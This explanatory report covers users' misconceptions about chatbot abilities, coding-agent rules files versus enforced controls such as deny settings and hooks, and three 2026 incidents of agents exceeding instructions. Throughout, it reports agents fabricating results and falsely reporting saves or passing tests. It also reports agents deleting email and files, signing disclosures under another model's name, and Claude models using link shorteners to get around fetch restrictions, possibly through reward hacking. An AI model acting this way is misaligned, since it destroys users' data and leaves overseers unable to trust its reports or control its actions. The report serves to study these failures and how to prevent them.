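Other users noticed that the chatbot had made up its results. One had asked for a random number to decide each move in a chess-style game, and kept asking how the chatbot had drawn the numbers until it admitted that they were "purely hypothetical examples". Another ran a script the chatbot had supplied and got 6,565,536, where the chatbot had said 7,155,072. The chatbot replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error", a wrong explanation that fits a careless person better than a language model.

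Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 WildChat conversations on all subjects. It labeled 63% of them as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The 79% overstates how often users missed the failure, because someone who notices an error and closes the window also leaves no sign, and most of the conversations had only one request. Where the user wrote more than once, the share fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four recent models answer 2,000 of the old requests. Failures were much rarer and most were still invisible, but these were all single exchanges, so the user had no second message in which to complain.

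### Asking again

WildChat stores a scrambled version of each user's internet address, so O'Brien and colleagues could check whether the same kind of mistake came from the same address in more than one conversation. This is only a rough way to track individual people, who may share an address or use several.

| Ability | Conversations with a refusal | Addresses that asked in two or more conversations |
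|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 25.3% | 18% (26 of 144) |
| Working out sums | 25.9% | 9% (7 of 77) |
| Running code | 35.7% | 10% (7 of 70) |
| Non-text output | 62.9% | 0% (0 of 62) |

Nearly half of all conversations asking the chatbot to read web pages came from the 26 addresses that kept making such requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users learn about a limit on their own when they can see the failure. A missing picture is obvious, but a summary of a page the chatbot never read looks much like a summary of one it did. The difference between abilities remained after they accounted for how much each address used the chatbot.

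The researchers also offer another explanation: people who hit an obvious failure may have taken the task elsewhere and stopped appearing in the logs, while those who got a convincing fabrication had more reason to come back. The table only partly supports the idea that refusals correct users' belief that the system has an ability. The system refused to do sums and to read web pages at almost the same rate, yet users returned to web pages twice as often. The refusal rates also aren't strictly comparable, because for every ability except reading web pages, the researchers left out conversations in which the user happily accepted a program instead. This makes refusals look more common for those abilities.

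### Belief, probe or pasted homework

Users may ask a chatbot for something it can't do without believing that it can. Some of the simplest sums may have been tests of the chatbot. Other users paste in a whole assignment, including the instruction to attach a screenshot, without considering which parts a chatbot can do. The researchers flagged 31% of the conversations about sums and 27% of those asking for non-text output as possible coursework. For these reasons, they refer only to potential misconceptions. Their coders reached substantial agreement on what counted only after discussion. The site that hosted the chatbot mainly attracts people who work with software, so the logs are weak evidence about the general public.

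Some beliefs rarely show up in chat logs. A user who expects the same prompt to produce the same answer reveals this only by repeating the prompt and remarking on the difference, and few do. O'Brien and colleagues could therefore say little about the simplest form of the program-like view. This belief is easier to find in interviews. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people, mostly young, use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Participants commonly believed that the same question would get the same response later, as long as Copilot's sources had not changed.

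### The same mistake with today's assistants

Many current assistants can search the web, run code and remember past conversations, so much of what O'Brien and colleagues counted as a mistake would no longer be one. But these abilities vary with the product, subscription, settings and connected accounts, often while the interface looks the same, so a user's belief about what an assistant can do may be correct at home but wrong at work. In Seymour's study, Copilot could search, and participants trusted its answers more when they came with citations, without feeling a need to check them. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants frequently blamed their own prompts.

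Failures like the 2pm reminder still occur in recent models. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. With no tools available, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies, either by promising what they could not deliver or, less often, by claiming to have done it already. The automatic grader was too strict, but the rate is still at least 31.5% if every doubtful case counts in the models' favour. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it was also the grader. Users of a leading model will therefore rarely see this failure, while users of a cheap customer-service bot will perhaps see it quite often. The failure shows only later, when no reminder comes the next morning, and the user may well suspect the phone's notification settings instead of the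 model.

A model that has the right tool may still fail to use it. When Tang and colleagues gave the small models a memory tool, 10.4% of replies falsely stated that something had been saved. Describing in the system prompt what the models could and could not do cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

Asking the assistant what it can do is an unreliable check, because it can get that wrong too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined failures that users reported and found that the assistant had misrepresented its tools or abilities in 3.1% of them, for example by falsely claiming it could send email. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed a tool that a task depended on and instructed nine models to stop if the task had become impossible. GPT-5.5 carried on in 23.5% of cases and the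 worst model, a small one, in 73.9%. O'Brien and colleagues would prefer the interface to list which common abilities are missing. Until it does, a user can test an ability by asking for something the model could not guess, such as the third sentence of a page published that morning, rather than something it can answer without the ability, such as 1 + 1.

Users now also make the opposite mistake and underestimate what a chatbot remembers. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot remembers only within one chat window. People who believe this open a new chat to get rid of an instruction that has gone wrong. That would always have worked on the WildChat site, but in a product with memory switched on, the old instruction can carry over to the new chat, and the chatbot then seems to be ignoring the new request.

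## Rules files for coding agents: instructions mistaken for enforcement

To keep instructions from one session with a coding agent to the next, developers write them in a rules file, which the product copies into the context window each session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, while many other agents read AGENTS.md. These files usually sit in the project's main folder, next to configuration files that ordinary software follows exactly. A line such as "Never edit the database folder" looks like one more setting, which makes the program-like view easy to adopt.

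*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) describes how a developer maintains a configuration file and trusts the agent to follow it in every session, although the file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent did.

### How the text reaches the model

Claude Code puts the contents of CLAUDE.md into a user message directly after the system prompt and before the task. It adds an introduction telling the model that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them exactly as written (reproduced in Xu and Wu, 2026, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*). Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, delivers AGENTS.md in a similar message without the emphatic line. In both products, the rules are still only text from which the model computes its next token.

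Anthropic promises users much less than that introduction requires of the model. *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page for these files, describes them as "context, not enforced configuration" and offers "no guarantee of strict compliance". If two rules contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

Claude Code joins the user's rules file and the project's rules file into one text, whereas in many programs a project's setting replaces the user's setting of the same name. An old preference and the newer rule meant to replace it can therefore both be in the context. A file in a subfolder loads only when the agent opens something in that folder, and after compaction it is missing until the agent does so again. Claude Code rereads the main file after compaction, so a rule is safer there than in the conversation. Users can type `/context` to see which files have loaded.

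An enforced control works outside the model. Take the rule "Never run npm publish", a command that releases a software package to the public. In CLAUDE.md, those words make the model less likely to write the command. As a "deny" permission setting, the same rule is a pattern that Claude Code compares with each command before running it. The model can still write the command, but Claude Code won't run it. A hook is a program that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as before every use of a tool, and it can also block the action. (Permission prompts, which leave the decision to the user, are a further kind of control.)

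Controls also have limits. A pattern blocks only the commands it matches, and some hooks use a language model to decide, so the hook always runs but its decision can vary. Still, Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says "an instruction is the wrong tool" for prohibitions that must never fail. It says a model can break a written rule in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or because a file it opened contains hostile instructions.

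### What developers write in them

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examines 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In October 2026, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median set of instructions was 818 words long. Language models sorted the statements by type and found at least one rule in 98.2% of the projects with such files and a prohibition in 77.8%. Developers gave no reason for 74.0% of their directives. Zarzycki checked the sorting on only 60 statements and agreed with the models about four times in five on whether a statement was a rule or a description, so the decimals in percentages based on it deserve little weight.

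Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 practitioners for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, and 77.8% reported changing their rules to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a new prohibition without changing the old rules. In the histories of 83 projects, however, developers mostly added background or filled out existing rules. In both cases, the rules file tends to grow, and each new prohibition looks as if it has fixed a problem.

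The wording of a security rule reveals little about how much protection it provides. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which a language model identified 870 security rules. A built-in Claude Code control could fully enforce between 4% and 16% of these rules without extra programming, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. The figure was 4.4% under the strict standard, which two security practitioners helped to set by labelling a sample.

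A deny setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. The built-in settings cannot enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they can recognise commands and file locations but cannot inspect what the agent is about to save. Both rules are short, plain prohibitions, and a developer reading the file could not tell which one a setting could enforce. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because the developer states a requirement and gets no feedback, whereas faulty code produces an error or a failed test.

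The remaining rules may still have been protected, because Yan did not count hooks or look at whether teams had checks elsewhere. Yan also searched by keyword, which caught about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files. Neither Yan nor Zarzycki asked developers whether they believed their rules were enforced, and someone can write "never" in a rules file knowing that it is only advice. The files show how much developers entrust to rules files, but whether they believe the rules are enforced has to be inferred.

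### How often agents comply

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance in real projects. The researchers took 621 versions of rules files and the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while each version was in force. A language model wrote a small test program for each rule whose effect would be visible in the saved files. This excluded rules such as "run the linter", since running a style checker leaves no trace there. The researchers found at least one relevant commit for 2,053 rules.

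On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few individual rules came near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time and 37.3% of them never. Small samples exaggerate this split, because the median rule had only three relevant commits and a quarter of the rules had one. But among the 819 rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still followed either every time or never. If agents had the same 60% chance of following every rule in each commit, that would be true of only about 9% of rules with five commits (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09).

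Faulty tests explain some of this. One of the researchers checked 94 of the test programs by hand and found that 71.3% faithfully implemented the rule. A common error was to treat an example in the rule, such as a particular filename, as a requirement, so an agent that followed the rule would fail every time. Other programs passed any commit in which they found nothing relevant, which would make an agent that broke the rule look compliant. The 60% average is therefore rough. The split is harder to dismiss, and it matters when developers judge a rules file by the successes they see. A developer who sees an agent keep ten formatting rules may conclude that it "follows the file", but those successes are weak evidence that it will keep an eleventh rule.

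Wording can also make a large difference, but in a direction developers might not expect. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one trivial rule to the rules files for 86 programming tasks. The agent had to put the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The researchers worded the rule four ways and ran each version three times per task. They counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

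| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify… without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The "never" wording had the lowest score on three of the models, though to a person it sounds like the strongest of the four. On Sonnet 5, the plain request scored four times as high. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each kind, and "never… without" is a double negative, so a simpler prohibition might do better. Giving a reason made no real difference on Opus 5, lowered the score on Sonnet 5 and raised it on gpt-oss-120b, so a developer can't assume that a rule perfected on one model will work on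 another. The two open models also ran in a different agent program, which may partly explain their very low scores.

Tsuchida and colleagues also cite somewhat higher figures from a benchmark called OctoBench, where agents complied with individual rules between 80% and 86% of the time. Anthropic recommends keeping each rules file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence. But according to Tsuchida and colleagues, McMillan found that varying the file's length and structure, the position of the rule, and the presence of conflicting rules did not change compliance.

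### Rules the agent never opens

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. Some ban such contributions. Others require contributors to disclose their use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a particular step to a human. Projects often put these rules in a contributor guide, which human newcomers are expected to read but coding agents don't load automatically.

In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (July 2026), Yang, He and Zhou tested whether coding agents check a project's rules on AI contributions. They gave four agents 106 real bug reports from 49 repositories, along with each project's files as they stood before the fix. When the rules weren't in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs. None of the four refused to contribute to a project that bans AI work, in 29 or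 30 runs each, and none handed over a step reserved for a human, in 9 or 10 runs each.

In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent had never opened the file that contained the ban, so the project's published policy was not in the model's context. But a maintainer who receives one of these contributions might well conclude that the agent had ignored the ban.

Yang and colleagues then copied the relevant rule into AGENTS.md, where the agent would receive it. Disclosure rose from 17% to 60% of runs for GPT-5.3-Codex, from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5 and from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but did not improve for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Refusal rates hardly changed, as GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents never did. The researchers also told agents that had broken a rule which rule it was and asked them to fix the violation. Each of the four agents ran the required checks in at least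 84% of the cases where it had skipped them. When the remedy was to withdraw the contribution, however, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. The ban also conflicted with the task, because the prompt asked for a fix that the project didn't allow. The person who started the agent would think it had done the job well, even though the maintainer would see that it had broken a rule. The conflict between the ban and the task doesn't explain why, in the final round, the agents kept their work after being explicitly asked to withdraw it.

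Some agents appeared to comply but gave false information. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes disclosed the use of AI but signed the work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. A project that checked only that the form was filled in would have counted both as compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

### Obeying one rule by breaking another

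An agent can also read every rule and still have to break one. Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, found this by accident in October 2026, in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Dhuri had preregistered the test, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Four coding agents built features in small web services, with and without a 278-word rules file, and Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests.

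One rule in the file required an idempotency key for any operation that a caller might retry, and gave payments as an example. An idempotency key is a label that a caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid, for example, charging a card twice. Another rule was to implement "exactly what each task asks", and the tasks did not mention the keys.

Codex CLI added the requirement to operations that the task had not named, so its services rejected any request without a key, and the hidden tests never sent a key. Its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, and it lost points in 6 of its 12 repositories. With a neutral file of about the same length, it scored 100%. The other three agents kept to the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

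Codex CLI broke the rule about doing exactly what the task asks, but it was the only one of the four agents that followed the rule about keys. A third line in the file arguably favoured its choice, since it told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. If Dhuri's hidden tests had required a key, the same programs would have ranked in the opposite order.

In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, while more than half of the hidden tests failed. The agent's own tests did pass, because it had written them to fit its reading of the rules. A user who thinks of the agent as a person would probably call these reports lies. Naming the operations that need a key would remove the clash, which scolding the agent for dishonesty would not do.

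This is one researcher's result on a small set of projects. Dhuri wrote the rules, tasks and tests, and ran each combination once. The 11 misleading reports came from only four repositories, because later steps built on earlier ones. Dhuri hadn't planned the clash, so the explanation came after the results. However, the added requirement does appear in Codex CLI's messages in all six affected repositories.

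### Rules files still steer strongly

Xu and Wu found that agents still pay considerable attention to rules files. They built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file asked for one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might tell the agent to report messages with `print` when every existing module used a logging tool. They asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to add a feature, which forced the agent to choose between the two conventions four or five times.

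The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%). Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own rules file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

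They attribute this to training. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that a malicious web page can't redirect an agent. The model receives a rules file as an instruction and the code as tool output, so it follows an outdated rule over the code the rule once described. This explanation fits the effect of the added sentence, though other explanations could too.

Cai and colleagues also found signs that rules influence agents in real projects. Across 160 rule changes, the share of project files that complied with the rule rose from 49.1% before the change to 72.1% after it. Developers who rewrite a rule may tidy the code at the same time, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

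The gap between 90% in Xu and Wu's experiment and 60% in the commits Voria and colleagues studied probably has several causes. Xu and Wu used small projects, short sessions and recent models, and counted only rules about choices the agent had to make. Voria and colleagues studied whatever rules developers had written, using imperfect tests.

When a rules file strongly influences an agent, developers find it harder to stop seeing the file as a program. A file that the agent follows nine times out of ten behaves enough like configuration that a developer stops checking. Strong influence also leads developers to misjudge why the agent did something. A developer who has forgotten an old line in CLAUDE.md sees the agent write in a style the project abandoned and concludes that it never looked at the code. In Xu and Wu's runs, the agent had looked at the code and then followed the file.

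### What a clean record proves

Even very reliable rules fail often when there are many of them. Suppose that twenty rules apply to a task and an agent follows each one in 97% of runs. If breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely that the agent breaks another, the chance that it follows all twenty is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

So about 46% of runs break at least one rule, assuming failures are independent. If all the failures fell in the same few runs, 97% of runs would be clean, and if no run had more than one failure, only 40% would be. The 97% compliance rate for each rule is not pessimistic either. At 85%, near the top of the OctoBench range, an agent would follow every rule in about 4% of runs, again assuming independence.

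Most developers look at the question from the other side. They have seen the agent keep an important rule many times and want to know how far to trust it. Suppose that they have watched thirty runs without a failure. If the agent breaks the rule with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of thirty clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

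An agent that breaks the rule in 9.5% of runs would still produce thirty clean runs in a row about one time in twenty. After thirty clean runs, the developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below nearly 10%. To conclude that it is below 1%, the developer would need 299 clean runs.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Thirty short sessions on similar tasks are weak evidence of how the agent will behave in a long session after compaction, or on a task where two rules conflict. By the same arithmetic, the thirty runs without a refusal in the study of contribution rules are compatible with an agent that would refuse nearly one time in ten. Yang and colleagues use a more cautious two-sided method, which puts the upper limit at 11.6% for those thirty runs and at 33.6% for the nine runs without a handover.

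A failure rate somewhere under 10% may be fine for a naming convention, since a reviewer can correct a violation in a minute, but it is far too high for a rule against deleting customer data.

### The same rules as outside checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that converts the lines of a rules file into checks that run outside the coding model. To enforce a ban on an npm command, for instance, the tool puts a small program, also named npm, where the computer will find it before the real one. When the agent issues an npm command, the substitute compares it with the ban and either passes it to the real npm or blocks it and returns an error that names the rule. Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or map which parts of the program depend on which.

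Sharma had an agent running on GPT-5.2 attempt 300 bug fixes in 12 established Python projects under three conditions. With the rules only in the prompt, 67.0% of the finished changes broke no rules. The rate was 88.3% when ContextCov returned errors for up to five rounds of correction, and 50.3% when a second language model reviewed the changes against the same rules file. The agent fixed more bugs with ContextCov's checks (172) than without them (159).

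Sharma, the sole author, used the same checks to give feedback and to score the results, so the agent with ContextCov was in effect told how it would be scored. The checks also contained mistakes. Human reviewers examined a sample of the violations the checks had found in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% of them correct. The result for commands is easier to trust than the overall percentage, because a blocked command doesn't run. No forbidden commands or breaches of the projects' structure remained at the end, only violations of code style.

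Converting a rule into a check also shows how vague the rule was. ContextCov turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three rival programs throughout the project, although the developer may have meant only one folder. The developer can open the check and correct that interpretation before any agent starts work. If the rule exists only as prose, the developer usually doesn't discover a different interpretation until it shows up in the agent's output.

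Some rules are hard to enforce automatically. "Never put customer secrets in logs", for example, requires judging what counts as a secret, and a pattern can catch only the forms that somebody thought of. For such rules, the file backed by a human reviewer may be the best tool available. Yan proposes that agent products show beside each written rule whether a control backs it, and mark rules without one as advice, but did not test whether this would change how developers rely on the rules. For bans and required approvals, Yang and colleagues recommend a control that doesn't depend on the agent, such as an automatic check that blocks the change or a mandatory human review.

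## Three incidents in which agents acted against instructions

In 2026, three cases of agents overstepping their instructions made the news. An agent deleted a researcher's email after she had told it to wait for approval. Another deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files while rebuilding a test environment. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had got past restrictions on other organisations' websites. Journalists described all three in similar terms, writing that agents went rogue, ignored orders or tried to break in. But the causes were probably quite different, and a remedy for one would have done little for the others.

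### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is the director of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In early 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026). The better-known version, "confirm before acting", appears to be her own shorthand from the post that made the incident famous.

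The routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox and, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, had gained Yue's trust on small tasks. When she connected the agent to her real inbox, which was much bigger, it began deleting messages without asking. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she reached the Mac mini it was running on. She described the dash there as "like I was defusing a bomb". ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reproduces her post, dated 23 February 2026.

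Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reported more than 200 deleted emails, ForkLog wrote that the agent deleted everything indiscriminately, and the title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt ("reportedly tried"). All three rely on Yue's posts, so she is the only witness, though a fairly credible one because the story embarrassed her.

Many readers saw the incident as disobedience. The Daily Star's headline described the agent as going rogue, and TechBriefly's described it as ignoring instructions. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, combines the program-like and person-like views in one sentence, in which Yue experienced a "malfunction" and the agent "ignored her commands". Others focused on Yue. Fortune (2026) wrote that she became the most talked about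 person at Meta for "being caught out", and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes someone asking whether she had done it intentionally. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post that collects her comments.

Her own explanation was that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. A large inbox soon fills the context window, and a summary then replaces the older text. If the summary keeps the task of clearing the inbox but leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the agent carries on clearing it. On this account, the agent did not defy the rule, because the rule was no longer in its context.

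How likely is that? In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues, summaries dropped the rule in 75% of sessions, and the agent deleted email in 37.3% of those and 8% of the rest. Given that a deletion has happened after compaction, the chance that the rule was missing is

0.75 × 0.373 ÷ (0.75 × 0.373 + 0.25 × 0.08) ≈ 0.93

The answer depends a lot on how often summaries drop rules. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries dropped only 19% of user constraints. Replacing 0.75 with 0.19 and 0.25 with 0.81 lowers the chance to about 52%. Neither study used Yue's setup, and the 8% comes from just two sessions. Yue could check her own session, which is better evidence than this arithmetic. The agent's later statement that it remembered the rule is weak evidence, since her question had just put the rule back into the context. Compaction is therefore the probable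 but unproven cause.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent failed to stop, because Yue's commands from the phone were new text that compaction hadn't had a chance to remove. A product may hold a chat message until the current series of actions ends, and once the model receives the message, it makes stopping more likely but doesn't guarantee it. On a phone, either case would look as if the agent had received her commands and kept going. Running to the computer worked because she could stop the agent there without relying on the model.

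The weeks of testing on a small inbox misled her. If that inbox never filled the context window, the agent never had to follow the rule after compaction, so she couldn't have learned from those tests how it would behave then. She might have found out by trying the agent on a copy of the full inbox.

The appropriate remedy is an enforced control that lets the agent read messages in the mailbox but not delete them. The agent then could not have deleted the email even if it had lost the rule. Copying the rule into a file that the product reloads after compaction would have helped, but not reliably. Scolding the agent or wording the rule more firmly at the start would have helped little if the product later removed the text.

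### The deleted project

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That is roughly 470 files a second, too fast for anyone watching the screen to do much about it. The post has since disappeared, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it at the time.

According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. It completed most of its tasks. One task was to rebuild a testing environment, where developers can try changes without touching the live files. The environment contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders stored elsewhere. They let a test copy use the project's real data without duplicating it.

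A program that deletes a folder usually deletes its contents first, including any subfolders, and then removes the empty folder. When it reaches a junction, which is a link to another folder, it should remove the link and leave the target alone. If it treats the junction as an ordinary folder, it follows the link and deletes the files in the target. SC Media UK attributes the deletions to this error. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, adds that the agent itself had written the clean-up script that deleted the files.

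To defy the order to leave the live files alone, the agent would have had to recognise them as live and delete them anyway. If the reported cause is right, it misidentified them because their addresses, as the script read them, began with the name of the test folder. TechRadar nonetheless wrote of an agent "going rogue on your own files", and Fadilpašić (2026) put the agent's apology in the headline of *'I broke something'*, which makes it sound as if the agent knew the deletion was wrong.

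A stricter instruction, such as "Delete only what is inside the test environment," would not have helped, because the script already appeared to be following that rule. A simple outside check could also have failed, because a pattern that allows deletions under the test folder's address would have allowed these deletions too. The check would have to work out where each link leads before comparing addresses.

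The program-like view is more useful here than it usually is with language models, because the script was ordinary software with a bug. Running it again on the same folders would presumably delete the same files. The view is less useful for predicting what happens if the agent starts over, since the next script might handle the links correctly.

The explanation is specific and describes a familiar kind of programming error. But it rests on one anonymous developer's account of their own loss, and users can misidentify the cause of such losses. On Hacker News, a programmer who had blamed Claude Code for destroying unsaved changes later traced the damage to a tool of their own, which reset the folder every time it checked for updates. TechRadar used the word "allegedly" in its headline, and Developpez.com reported the deletion in the conditional mood.

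Similar deletions can have different causes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent mistaking a user's home folder for a temporary backup, an error much like the one with the junctions. SmarterArticles describes a test by Yubin Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, asked to clean up, deleted every file it found, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The agent seems to have read "clean up" too broadly. A clearer instruction might have prevented that deletion, but it would not have helped a script identify which folders were links, as the junction case required.

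Reddit users mostly blamed the developer. Fadilpašić summed up their view with a slang term for people who take a risk and suffer the consequences, and SC Media UK reports that they criticised the lack of a remote backup. The missing backup explains why the loss was permanent, since the incident also damaged the Git repository, which recorded every saved version of the project. It doesn't explain why the agent deleted the files, and a developer who only added a backup would still have the same faulty script.

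A better fix would be to run such jobs where they cannot change the live files, such as on another machine or under an account with read-only access to them. A trial run that listed every file's real location would also have exposed the links before anything was deleted. The remote backup is still worth having for mistakes nobody has anticipated.

### The restrictions Claude got past

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups unintended actions by the company's own models into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the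 model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

The coverage varied in how much intent it attributed to the model. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, closely followed the report. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, used wording that suggested the agents had set out to get into the sites. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, presented Anthropic's four categories as four events. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

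"Tried to break into" is an overstatement if it means that the models' goal was to get in. They were working on tasks that people had given them, and the restrictions were blocking them from getting a result. Even in more serious security incidents earlier in the year, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide the evidence.

Calling the October cases a glitch would be just as wrong, because the models' actions were closely connected to the rules they broke. When software crashes or misreads a folder, what it does next has no particular connection to the rule it breaks. But when a model meets a limit on its fetching tool and then sends the same request through a link shortener, the detour makes sense only because of the limit. Dennett's intentional stance works well for this kind of behaviour. Someone who expected the model to look for another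 way in would have predicted it better than someone who expected an error message.

The word "glitch" also suggests an isolated fault that goes away once someone patches it. Anthropic saw these actions both in evaluations and in everyday internal use, and across several kinds of restriction. Repairing one website would leave the tendency in place for the next one. (The forms fit this pattern less well. One of them was an invented tip to the police, as Rijo reports, and it is harder to see what obstacle that got around.)

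Anthropic has the records of what its models did, so the actions are well established. The severity is harder for outsiders to judge, because the company withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. Anthropic says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic's sandbox just touched the real internet* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, asks "Minimal for whom?" The company has an obvious interest in calling the impact minimal, although it also chose to publish the cases.

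The cause is even less certain. According to claudenews, Anthropic guesses that generous rewards in training may have taught the models to treat a workaround as success, which would be a form of reward hacking. That explanation is plausible, but the report of it is second-hand.

Anthropic immediately cut off live web access in all its internal evaluations, which works whatever the cause. If the guess about training is right, a lasting fix also requires changing the rewards, which only the developer can do. Users can still expect workarounds. If an agent runs into a paywall and returns the article anyway, it is worth reading the action log before using the result.

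The three cases also differ in what a repeat of the task would probably produce, and in what evidence would settle the cause:

| Incident | Was the limit in the model's context? | What a repeat would probably do | Evidence that would settle the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Not if compaction had dropped it | Go well on a small inbox; sometimes delete email on a large one | The summary that replaced the earlier text |
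| The 48,000 files | The task was, but the links disguised where the files were | Delete the same files if the old script runs again; perhaps not with a new script | The script and a list of the links |
| Anthropic's cases | Usually, because the model had run into it | Look for another way around, in this task or a different one | The same tasks run on models trained with different rewards |

### How often agents exceed their authority

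Three incidents in the news cannot show how common such behaviour is. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. In its tests, agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%, which is the rate SmarterArticles cites.

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, a description of what counts as completing it, and a list of actions that exceed the instruction. In one task, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. A run counts as overstepping if the agent takes any action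 on the list, whether or not it causes harm.

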